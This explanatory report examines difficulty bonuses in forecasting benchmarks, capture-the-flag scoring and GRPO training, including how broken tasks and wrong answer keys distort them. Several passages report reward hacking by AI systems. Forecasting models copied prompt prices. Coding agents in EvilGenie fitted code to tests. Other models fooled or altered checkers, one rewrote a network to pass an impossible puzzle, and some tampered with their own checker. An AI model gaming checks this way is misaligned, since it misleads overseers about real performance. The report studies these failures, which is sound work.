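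Entrants could gain more by choosing their questions if the rules allowed it. Dominus found that when the market's error on a question rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.07. The adjustment therefore gives too much credit on questions where the market's error is large. Entrants could find many of these in advance by looking for prices near 50%. The average adjusted score differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. But a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the system enters a forecast of 50% for any it leaves unanswered. The superforecasters' mix of questions gave them no advantage.

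On the main leaderboard, models can see a market price from about ten days before the due date. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that several models copied this price, which exploits information in the prompt instead of an error in the difficulty estimates. GPT-4.5 gave the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. The difficulty adjustment limits the benefit of copying, because someone who copied the due-date price would score exactly the same as the market, and the older price is slightly less accurate. Copying still helps a weak forecaster. The benchmark's own test models scored a median of about 16 points higher when they could see the price, on a scale where perfect forecasts earn 100.

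The comparison between people and AI depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment makes a similar criticism in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, though the company sells human forecasts. The published scale also shifts with the question pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 without any change in their forecasts, because the average question had become harder.

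### Points that fall with every solve

In a capture-the-flag contest, hacking teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings called flags. Under the older scoring method, organizers set each task's points in advance. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) describes contests of this kind, in which players could see every task's value and attempt any task they liked. Players could therefore look for the easiest tasks among those worth the same number of points.

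Many contests now use dynamic points, which fall as more teams solve a task. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a section of the manual for a popular contest platform, gives a formula that starts each task at a set value and lowers it in proportion to the square of the number of solves, down to a minimum. If a task starts at 500 points and reaches its minimum of 100 after 20 solves, it is worth 475 after five solves and 400 after ten. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in attacking AI systems with malicious instructions. That contest multiplied a level's points by 0.85 for each team that solved it, so ten solves left about a fifth of the original value.

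CTFd introduced a scoring method that lowers a task's value as more teams solve it, because designers often misjudge difficulty. The reduction also applies to teams that solved the task earlier, so no team keeps a bonus by reaching an overvalued task first. The solve count is still an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a task may have few solves only because few teams tried it.

Here the entrants do affect the difficulty label. Registering fake teams to add solves is a poor way to gain on a rival, because a team can submit only flags it has, and when a task it has solved drops in value, it loses at least as many points as any rival does. A team gains by keeping others from solving the tasks it has solved, so that those tasks stay labeled as hard. Longtime players recall people deleting flags from badly secured servers, or reporting a fake social-media profile until the site removed it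 and the flag with it. These are anecdotes, and such sabotage would help under fixed points too, but dynamic points add to the reward.

A less conspicuous method is flag hoarding, which means solving a task but delaying the submission. A task's final value depends on its final number of solves, so delay alone doesn't preserve the points. But it hides from other teams that the task is solvable, and *Things we will not implement*, from the contest platform rCTF, notes that teams use the live standings to choose what to work on. Hack The Box's *What is a CTF?* says that dynamic points prevent hoarding, but the rules of Hackclub FERI, a university contest with dynamic points, still ban it.

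Dynamic points discourage teams from giving flags away because every extra solve lowers the giver's own score, as ZeroDays' *Rules* warns players. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) describes a stricter version in a secure-programming contest, where teams that found the same bug split a fixed number of points equally.

Extra points for hard tasks can't separate teams that solve every task. At the BSidesSF contest in San Francisco, the hardest tasks can be worth ten times as much as the easiest. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), 16 teams solved every task in 2026, and the top ten had fully automated the work with AI agents. Those 16 teams tied on points, so speed decided their order. At harder contests such as DEF CON, the tasks that AI couldn't solve still decided the winner as of April 2026, because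 dynamic scoring had made the others worth much less.

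## What does a difficulty bonus do to a model that cannot choose its tasks?

When a model has to answer every problem the training system draws, a difficulty bonus can affect only how strongly each attempt changes the model. In GRPO, the most common method, a bonus added to the reward often has no effect. Researchers have directly tested many ways of giving hard tasks more weight, but they have mostly indirect evidence about what happens when the difficulty labels behind those weights are wrong.

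### How GRPO scores eight attempts

For each problem, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, eight in this example.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The method calculates the mean of the eight rewards and their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are.
4. Each attempt gets an advantage:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

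5. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose one of eight attempts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.3307, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875/0.3307 = 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.125/0.3307 = −0.38. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65.

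### Why a bonus on the reward cancels out

Now suppose the designer decides this problem is hard and triples its reward. The correct attempt earns 3, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.992. The advantage is 2.625/0.992, which is still 2.65. Any multiplier scales both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ExpThink* that GRPO silently cancels difficulty signals in the reward before they reach the model.

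A penalty for wrong answers cancels in the same way. When only two rewards are possible, the advantage depends on how many attempts were correct, not on the values of the rewards. Zhang and Zuo gave wrong answers −1 instead of 0, partly to deter guessing, because the expected reward is then positive only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. On its own, this change would have done nothing. But their reward also included a small discount for long answers, and doubling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers roughly halves the discount's effect in groups with both kinds of answer. This may be why the average answer on AIME 2024 problems grew from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens (pieces of words) when they added the penalty, while accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.0%.

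### When a bonus gets through

A bonus does have an effect if the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, only subtracts the group mean, so tripling the reward triples the advantage, from 0.875 to 2.625 in the example. A bonus also has an effect if the method normalizes across tasks. Lite PPO divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which a bonus on one problem barely changes.

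A difficulty bonus also affects the update when the reward includes extra terms for length or format. If a correct answer earns 1 and tidy formatting earns 0.2, tripling the reward for correctness cuts the relative value of formatting from a fifth to a fifteenth. The update stays about the same size, but correctness makes up more of it. A bonus also has an effect if it differs between attempts at the same problem, as when a programming task gives extra reward for passing harder test cases.

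Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Overthinker's DIET* that dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can badly distort a length penalty. They made the penalty stronger when the pass rate was high, so that the model would be brief on easy problems and take its time on hard ones. Suppose the penalty varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of whether answers are right. If half the attempts are correct, the combined standard deviation is about 0.51, and dividing by it shrinks the penalty's spread to 0.2. If all of them are correct, the combined standard deviation is 0.1, so the penalty's spread becomes 1. The same penalty therefore counts five times as much on the second problem, an effect the designer did not intend.

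Their solution is to normalize correctness and length separately and apply the weight afterwards:

advantage = correctness advantage − α × length advantage

Here α is proportional to the pass rate. With this formula and a length target that also depended on difficulty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 50.2%, and its answers were 40.7% shorter. The version that combined the rewards first did so poorly that Chen and colleagues left it off their graph.

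### The weighting already built into GRPO

GRPO favors rare successes even without a bonus, as this table for groups of eight shows. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages.

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
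| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |

A correct attempt at the hardest of these problems counts seven times as much as one at the easiest. But the group contains only one such attempt, so the hardest problem doesn't get the most total weight. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a problem's total weight is 2G√(p(1 − p)), where G is the number of attempts and p is the pass rate. This peaks at a pass rate of 0.5, like the p(1 − p) rule for a plain flat reward, but falls more slowly on either side. A problem with one success in eight gets 66% of the maximum weight under GRPO and 44% under the plain rule. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a mild bonus to both very hard and very easy problems.

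A training method can give more weight to success on problems the model rarely solves without favoring rare solutions to those problems. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that in formal theorem proving, GRPO mostly reinforced proofs the model was already likely to write and largely ignored rare correct ones. GRPO gives all correct attempts at the same problem the same advantage, so proofs the model produces more often get reinforced more often.

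A difficulty bonus cannot help with a problem if every attempt fails, because it would only multiply zero. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems (15%) from the MATH data set. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) likewise concludes that the rarity of correct attempts limits learning on truly hard questions. A difficulty bonus in this kind of training therefore mainly affects problems the model already solves sometimes.

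### Methods that weight the advantage directly

A designer who wants hard problems to count for more can avoid the cancellation by applying the weight after the division. Zhang and Zuo's GRPO-LEAD multiplies the advantage of each correct attempt by

w(p) = 0.4 + 1.1 / (1 + e^(10(p − 0.75)))

This weight is about 1.5 when one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.64 when seven in eight do. The method weights wrong attempts by w(1 − p), so mistakes count for more on easy problems.

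Bian and colleagues divide by the number of correct attempts instead of the standard deviation. With plain right-or-wrong rewards, a single success out of eight attempts then has an advantage of 0.875, while each of seven successes has an advantage of 0.125/7, or about 0.018. Yu and colleagues tested two opposite approaches on the same model. Their "hard-focused" version divides the advantage by √p, and their "easy-focused" version divides it by √(1 − p). They halve both results to keep the maximum total the same as in GRPO.

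The next table compares these rules by how much a correct attempt counts when one in eight succeeds, relative to when seven do.

| Method | Ratio | Reported effect of the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-focused (Yu and colleagues) | 2.6 to 1 | Slightly ahead on two easier benchmarks |
| GRPO | 7 to 1 | Baseline |
| GRPO-LEAD (Zhang and Zuo) | 16 to 1 | AIME 2024: 43.8% to 45.8%; AIME 2025: 30.8% to 32.5% |
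| Hard-focused (Yu and colleagues) | 19 to 1 | Best on AIME 2025 |
| ExpThink (Bian and colleagues) | 49 to 1 | MATH-500: 77.4% to 82.2%; AIME 2024: 35.4% to 28.8% |

Giving hard problems more weight does not reliably improve results on them. ExpThink, which has the steepest rule, lost 6.6 points on the hardest benchmark in its comparison. Its answers also became about 40% shorter on average, which may have hurt on problems that need long solutions. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the rule that favored easy problems improved fastest early in training, and the rule that favored hard problems did better later, so the best weighting seems to depend on how far along the model is in training.

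The gains are also small. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so GRPO-LEAD's improvement of two points on the 2024 contest amounts to less than one extra problem. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* replaced the standard deviation with several functions of the pass rate. Average scores on five benchmarks were 60.0 with an exponential function, 59.9 with an inverse one and 59.0 with a linear one, compared with 59.4 for ordinary GRPO. Adding the exponential weight while keeping the standard deviation left the average at 59.4.

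Other studies report somewhat larger or steadier effects. Removing difficulty weighting from the method in *DIVA-GRPO* (2026) lowered the average on three benchmarks from 66.1 to 64.0. *ADORA* (2026) increased the weight of selected problems and beat plain GRPO with every multiplier it tried above 1 and up to 3. Multipliers between about 1.5 and 2.5 worked best, so the exact size of a moderate weight may not matter much.

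*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) groups problems by the number of correct attempts and adjusts each group's weight during training towards one divided by the group's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). This stops any one level of difficulty from dominating. On three models, the method beat GRPO by 1.4, 1.0 and 2.7 points. Dr. GRPO and Lite PPO, whose weights follow a fixed formula, mostly did no better than GRPO and in one case scored 2.1 points lower.

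Part of DARO's gain may come from discarding problems whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, as DAPO does. DARO still beat DAPO on all three models, by 2.4, 0.5 and 1.1 points, which suggests that adaptive weights are safer than guessing which problems deserve more attention.

### What a wrong label does to the weights

Unlike an agent that chooses its tasks, a model that must answer every problem can't seek out the ones with overstated difficulty, so wrong labels usually misdirect its training instead of giving it something to exploit. Manipulating the labels doesn't work either, at least within a single update. If the model deliberately fails some of its attempts at a problem to make the problem look hard, those attempts get a negative advantage whenever another attempt succeeds, so the update discourages them.

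If the designer doubles the weight of all the "hard" tasks in the earlier example, half with a success probability of 0.5 and half with 0.1, the easier half gets 74% of the extra training weight under the plain p(1 − p) rule and 62.5% under GRPO's square root. The truly hard tasks therefore get less of the extra weight than the designer intended, although tasks with a success rate of 0.5 are still reasonable to train on.

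When a model cannot choose its tasks, different label errors matter than when it can. If all the labels are too high by the same proportion, every update grows equally, which acts like a higher learning rate and leaves the balance between tasks unchanged. This was the easiest bias to exploit for an agent that could choose its tasks. Errors that differ between tasks shift the balance, and a few extreme ones could let a handful of problems dominate a batch.

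Fixed difficulty labels can go out of date during training, unlike weights calculated from the model's current attempts, as in GRPO-LEAD. *GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to click the right place on a screenshot, using a difficulty score fixed before training. The score came mainly from the starting model's success in eight test clicks, along with factors such as the size of the target. The method ranks the examples by this score, turns the rank into a multiplier, and applies it after calculating the advantages, so the weight doesn't cancel. It also caps the multiplier to stop noisy examples from dominating. This is sensible because a cap limits the damage from any one wrong label, whatever the cause.

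### When the rare success is a lucky guess

A model that can't choose its tasks can still choose how to answer them, and one option is to guess. Suppose a problem is beyond the model's ability, but a guess has a 2% chance of being right. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

About 15% of groups will therefore contain a success, nearly always only one. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible with eight attempts, and GRPO-LEAD raises it to nearly 4. The update then makes the whole answer more likely, including whatever bad reasoning came before the guess.

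Such cases could be a large share of the apparent breakthroughs on hard problems. A problem that the model can solve without guessing one time in eight produces exactly one success in 39% of groups, compared with 14% for the problem with a 2% chance of a lucky guess. If a training set had equal numbers of both kinds of problem, about a quarter of the lone successes would be lucky guesses.

A 2% guess rate is realistic for some mathematics problems. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted about 7,400 MATH problems by the form of their answers. For 24% of the problems, the answer was a whole number from −10 to 10, which a random guess in that range would hit 4.8% of the time. A group of eight such guesses includes a correct one 32% of the time. For another 23%, the answer was a whole number outside that range but between −100 and 100, and the guess rate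 was 0.5%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a group of eight random guesses includes a correct one 90% of the time.

Their remedy gives every correct attempt the same advantage, however rare it is, and scales the advantages of wrong attempts to balance the correct ones. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 34.2% with GRPO to 36.6%. The average gain was 4.5 points on benchmarks whose answers come from a small set and only 0.2 points on the others, as the guessing explanation predicts. However, DAPO reached 36.3%, with almost the same gain on the small-set benchmarks, even though it still gives a lone success a large advantage. The improvement may therefore have other causes.

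*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports a similar problem in a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions. The paper notes that complex medical questions often had simple, guessable answers, and that the model could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical reasoning. It did not test whether the large weight on rare successes caused the problem.

There is a good argument that lucky guesses mostly average out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO favors sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. A guess that succeeds 2% of the time fails the other 98%, and GRPO discourages those failures whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. But the proof assumes groups large enough for stable estimates, and eight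 attempts with one success are far from that. The assumption that sound reasoning succeeds more often is most doubtful on problems beyond the model's ability, which a difficulty bonus gives extra weight. On these problems, a serious attempt may always end in a wrong answer while a quick guess occasionally works.

### Weights based on human accuracy

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) ran the closest test of labels from outside the training process. They wanted models that answer questions about images to make fewer mistakes that people fail to notice. For each item, five volunteers had 20 seconds to judge whether a statement matched an image. The model's penalty for a wrong answer was proportional to the share of volunteers who did not judge that item correctly.

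The method then subtracts the group mean, which gives

advantage = (1 + k(1 − a)) × (reward − pass rate)

Here the reward is 1 or 0, and k sets the strength of the penalty. If k is 1, a question that all five people got wrong counts twice as much as one they all got right. Pang and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation because it would have cancelled the weight. They also adjusted k during training, raising it when the model made too many errors on questions that people found difficult.

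They trained three models and compared the results with DAPO. Accuracy on "elusive" errors, which people often missed or took a long time to judge, rose by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points. Accuracy on obvious errors rose by about 1 point or less, except for a 1.4-point gain on one model, and overall accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Removing the penalty from the new method lowered accuracy on elusive errors by 7.4 to 11.9 points. Accuracy improved mostly on the errors that the human labels had given extra weight, so the labels probably contributed more than a general increase in penalties would have.

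These labels are noisy, because an average of five judgments has a standard error of up to 0.22, so some items must have very inaccurate weights. The result therefore suggests that rough labels can still be useful when the model can't choose its tasks. It does not show that human difficulty is a good proxy for model difficulty, because the aim was to reduce errors that people miss, so human accuracy was close to what the designers cared about. The labels did carry some information about the models. Before training, the three models answered 50–66% of the obvious items correctly and 28–38% of the elusive ones.

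No published study appears to have corrupted difficulty weights on purpose. A simple test would shuffle Pang and colleagues' human scores among the questions, which keeps the same set of weights but attaches them to the wrong questions. If the model did just as well on elusive errors, the labels would not be the reason for the improvement. Shuffling only a tenth or a half of the scores would then show how quickly the benefit disappears. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found Dr. GRPO and DAPO no more robust than GRPO to corrupted answer keys, but it did not test errors in the weights.

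Yu and colleagues' easy-focused rule is the nearest substitute for a direct test, since it shifts weight in the opposite direction from a difficulty bonus. Reversing the emphasis changed which benchmarks improved most but did not ruin training. Together with the small differences between weighting formulas in other studies, this suggests that moderate errors in the weights would lower scores by a few points at most. But all those formulas change smoothly with the measured pass rate, while a fixed label can be badly wrong about one problem and right about the next. The effect of such uneven errors on training remains untested.

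## What if a task looks hard because it is broken?

A model may keep failing a task because the task is demanding, because the answer key is wrong, because the checker accepts only one of several valid answers, or because the task is impossible. The pass rate is low in all four cases, so a bonus based on the pass rate treats all four tasks as hard. Researchers have run direct experiments on wrong answer keys and broken tasks, but none of those experiments included a difficulty bonus, so the effect of adding one is an inference.

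Even a few broken tasks can make up a large share of those that look hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys, and the model rarely solves 95 of the other 950. If its answers also rarely match the wrong keys, 145 problems have a low pass rate. The broken problems are 5% of the whole set but 34% of those that earn the bonus.

Verifier errors are common enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers. One examined 226,000 answers that a verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The verifier had rejected these correct answers most often because they differed from the answer key only in language, formatting or notation.

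### Why the bonus goes to the wrong answer

Suppose the answer to a problem is 15 but the key says 18. The model answers 15 in 70% of its attempts and 18 in 5%, so its measured pass rate is 0.05. If the model succeeds at easy tasks 60% of the time and earns a reward of 1 for each success, the break-even reward for this problem is 0.6/0.05 = 12. The model then earns 12 for the wrong answer and nothing for the right one. A truly hard problem with the same pass rate has the same reward, but the model must learn something difficult to earn it regularly. On the broken problem, it only has to answer 18 more often.

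A model that can't choose its tasks has the same problem. If one of eight attempts matches an incorrect answer key, GRPO strongly reinforces that attempt and discourages the others, including any that are right. Gan and colleagues' rule would reinforce the wrong answer twice as strongly. A lucky guess has a similar effect, but here every update on the task favors the same wrong answer.

Faulty checkers can exaggerate difficulty too. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that had no answer key and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a model solved a hard problem 20% of the time, its measured pass rate would be about 10%, and the break-even reward would rise from 3 to almost 6. The model could earn more reward by learning what the checker accepts, without getting better at the problem. In one controlled experiment,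 a model started answering in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected answers in English.

### Hard examples and mislabeled ones

The same confusion arose in older research on supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples. The network's *loss* on an example measures how badly its prediction fits the label. A common formula is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network gives to the labeled answer. The loss is about 0.1 if q is 0.9, and about 3.9 if q is 0.02. An unusual photo of a dog correctly labeled "dog" might have a loss of 3.9, but so might a clear photo of a cat mislabeled "dog".

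Several methods from the late 2010s dealt with this by favoring examples with a low loss. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize exceptions, so mislabeled examples often have a high loss early in training. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trained two networks side by side, each on the examples in a batch where the other's loss was lowest. But selecting for low loss often left out hard examples with correct labels along with the mislabeled ones. A difficulty bonus instead gives the most weight to the kind of example that these methods discarded.

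Trusting low-loss examples can fail badly in reinforcement learning. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, half of which were labelled with wrong answers that the model itself could produce. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 24.8% before training, 35.5% after ordinary GRPO and 18.1% after GRPO with low-loss selection. They explain that a low loss here often means that all attempts at a problem succeeded or all failed, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

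### How much harm do wrong answers do?

Two papers from 2026 reached very different conclusions about the effect of wrong training answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found an average loss of 1.5 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the training answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all were wrong. With half the answers wrong, none of the five newer algorithms tested was consistently better than GRPO. One of them corrects for a known error rate, but it did no better even though the experimenters gave it the true rate.

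In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy usually stayed close to that of clean training when up to 30% of the training answers were wrong. Qwen models, which are heavily trained on mathematics, still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong answers. Llama models did worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

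| | *Noisy Data is Destructive* | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wrong answers | The starting model's own errors | The model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts |
| Check that they were wrong | Language models, a symbolic checker and inspection by hand | The training verifier |
| Problems | 12,769 with wrong answers, plus a clean set | Up to 2,048, each solved 1–15 times in 16 attempts |
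| Models in the main tests | One Qwen mathematics model (7 billion parameters) | Qwen and Llama models (1.5 to 8 billion) |
| Length of training | About 3 passes through the data | About 15 passes |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Test subjects | Mathematics | Mathematics, science and graph puzzles |

Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since results "close" to those of clean training could still be a point or two lower. But the papers clearly differ about what happens when half or more of the answers are wrong, even for similar Qwen models.

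Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming tasks and sometimes reversed the test results for all its attempts at a task. With a 20% chance of reversal, the model scored within one point of clean training, and with a 30% chance it scored about two points lower, although the uncertainty was larger than these differences. Reversing all the results for a task flips the sign of each attempt's advantage, so with a 30% chance the average update still points the right way, at 40% of its normal strength (0.7 − 0.3). The researchers also drew new errors each time a task came up, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error.

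Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile Plesner and colleagues' results with those of *Noisy Data is Destructive*. The distinction can't explain Rahman and colleagues' results, because they too used the model's own errors and kept them fixed throughout training.

A likelier explanation is that the model already tended to give the wrong answers more in one experiment than in the other. In *Noisy Data is Destructive*, the model earned 149% more reward on average when all the answers it was graded against were wrong than when they were right, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to give. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, reward generally fell as more of the answers were wrong. They had kept only problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts, spread evenly across success rates where possible. For many of these problems, the model probably gave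 the right answer more often than any single wrong one before training.

A theoretical result from Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They prove that training can make right answers more likely even on problems with wrong answer keys, because what the model learns from the other problems carries over. The proof requires that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one and that wrong keys are not too common. Still, no one has tested whether this difference explains the two papers' results.

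Other differences probably contributed. *Noisy Data is Destructive* used a learning rate five times as high and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas Rahman and colleagues used a small one. *Noisy Data is Destructive* also found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in an earlier data set were right, and removed them. If the same share of Rahman and colleagues' "wrong" answers were right, their error rates of 30% and 70% were really about 25% and 59%.

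The most relevant evidence for practical purposes comes from mistakes that people made. *Noisy Data is Destructive* checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7–12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. So the harm isn't limited to small models or to errors that researchers chose for their experiments.

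### Can the model produce the wrong answer?

A wrong key can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. Yang and colleagues call such a key active. If the model never gives that answer, the key is inactive and only wastes the attempts.

They trained the same model with each kind of error on 800 problems. For inactive errors, they replaced the right answer with text the model was unlikely to produce. For active errors, they used wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

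| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the keys were wrong, the model still learned from the 80 problems with correct keys if the errors were inactive, but ended up worse than it started if they were active. When half the keys were wrong, the difference was only 0.6 points, so active errors are not always much worse than inactive ones.

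A wrong answer label can harm training even if the model rarely matches it. In one test, *Noisy Data is Destructive* replaced every answer with a random one, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Most attempts would have failed, but accuracy fell 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. With 16 attempts at each problem, a single accidental match would have had an advantage of 3.87.

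These results imply that a difficulty bonus makes only some broken tasks worse. If the model never matches the key, it earns no bonus. If it usually matches the key, the task looks easy and the bonus is small, although ordinary training will still reinforce the error. A bonus based on the model's own pass rate does the most additional harm when the model occasionally gives the key's wrong answer, as in the example with 18 and 15. With fixed labels from another model or from people, the bonus could be large even when the trained model gives that wrong answer most of the time.

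### Correcting the answer key during training

Yang and colleagues propose a way to repair wrong keys called online label refinement. In each pass through the data, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the method records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. After a few passes, it replaces the key with the model's current most common answer if that answer meets two conditions:

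- The share for the most common answer has been rising, with an average slope above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.05 per pass generally worked best.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has come first in the most passes so far.

Suppose the answer key lists 18, but the model's most common answer is 15 in five consecutive passes, appearing in 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of eight attempts. The average slope is 0.0875 per pass, so the answer meets both conditions and the key changes to 15. The measured pass rate then rises to 0.75, which corrects the difficulty label and removes most of any bonus for low pass rates.

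When half the keys were wrong, the method raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% for active errors and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. Using only one of the two conditions lowered that accuracy by about 20%.

The method is least suited to the tasks that a difficulty bonus is meant to encourage. It assumes that the model's most common answer is becoming correct, but on a truly hard problem, the model may grow more confident in a mistake. The method would then replace a correct key with that mistake and reward the model for repeating it. Yang and colleagues exclude problems whose right answer the model can't produce at all. Even on the remaining problems, when 90% of the keys were active errors, the method raised accuracy only from the untrained model's 24.8% to 25.1%.

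### Do broken tasks encourage cheating?

A model may also respond to a broken task by attacking the checker. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where they could read and edit most of the tests. In nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Some of these problems had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one, chosen arbitrarily, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing.

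The table shows how often three agents submitted code that was written to fit particular test cases instead of solving the problem in general.

| Agent | 9 ambiguous problems | 145 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.2% | 0% |

Together, the agents did this in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous problems and 4 of 435 attempts at the others. The difference is too large to be luck, but the exact rates are unreliable because only nine of the problems were ambiguous. The researchers identified two of those nine while reviewing the agents' work, so cheating may have helped them notice those two. All three models are now well over a year old.

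A difficulty bonus would have made these nine problems more valuable. The agents solved them correctly and honestly in 5 of 27 attempts (19%), compared with about 59% for the other problems. The break-even bonus for an ambiguous problem would therefore be about 2.2, and an agent that passed the tests by cheating would also receive it.

Cheating also appeared in a test of about 80 open-weight models on 250 programming puzzles, most of them written by reasoning models. Each model made ten attempts at each puzzle, and a program searched the attempts for tricks that made the checker accept a wrong answer. Most models rarely cheated, and 10 to 15 models accounted for nearly all the cases. Models trained to reason at length cheated between 2 and 23 times as often as related models without that training. No model with a low rate of honest success cheated often, which suggests that finding these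 tricks takes some skill.

A small share of the puzzles were impossible, and some models recognized this before they cheated. One model worked out that a puzzle required millions of paths through a network that had only 1,024, then changed the network. But the published results don't compare cheating rates on possible and impossible puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the cheating was due to broken tasks. The results also show that cheating can distort measured difficulty, because a puzzle looks easier than it is when models pass it by fooling the checker.

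Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how difficulty affects what a model learns in training. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts that had to meet several requirements, such as a set number of sentences. It also received a hidden reward for using an unrelated word, "silver". The experimenters changed how the requirements counted towards the reward and measured how long the word took to appear in half of the responses.

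| Requirements for the main reward | How the model did | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement | Almost never succeeded | 38 |
| Meet only the easiest one | Succeeded from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one | Succeeded from the start | 51 |
| Average over all of them | Improved from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven | Improved from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hidden reward took over fastest when the model couldn't do the main task. When every attempt fails the main task, only the word "silver" makes their rewards differ. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, so very easy tasks are risky too. The experiment used a very small model and a planted reward, but Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in models that can tamper with their own checker. After early tampering fails, these models return to it most readily when honest reward is scarce.

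A checker's overall error rate doesn't reveal this danger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that consistent errors can slow training, stall it or ruin it, depending on their pattern. In one case, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word brought accuracy down to 0.6%, from the 85.6% reached with a correct checker. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

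A bonus for low pass rates would therefore favor tasks on which cheating is relatively attractive, as the results from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also suggested. The danger may be greater when a model writes the tasks itself, since it could earn the bonus by making them ambiguous.

### Filtering tasks by pass rate

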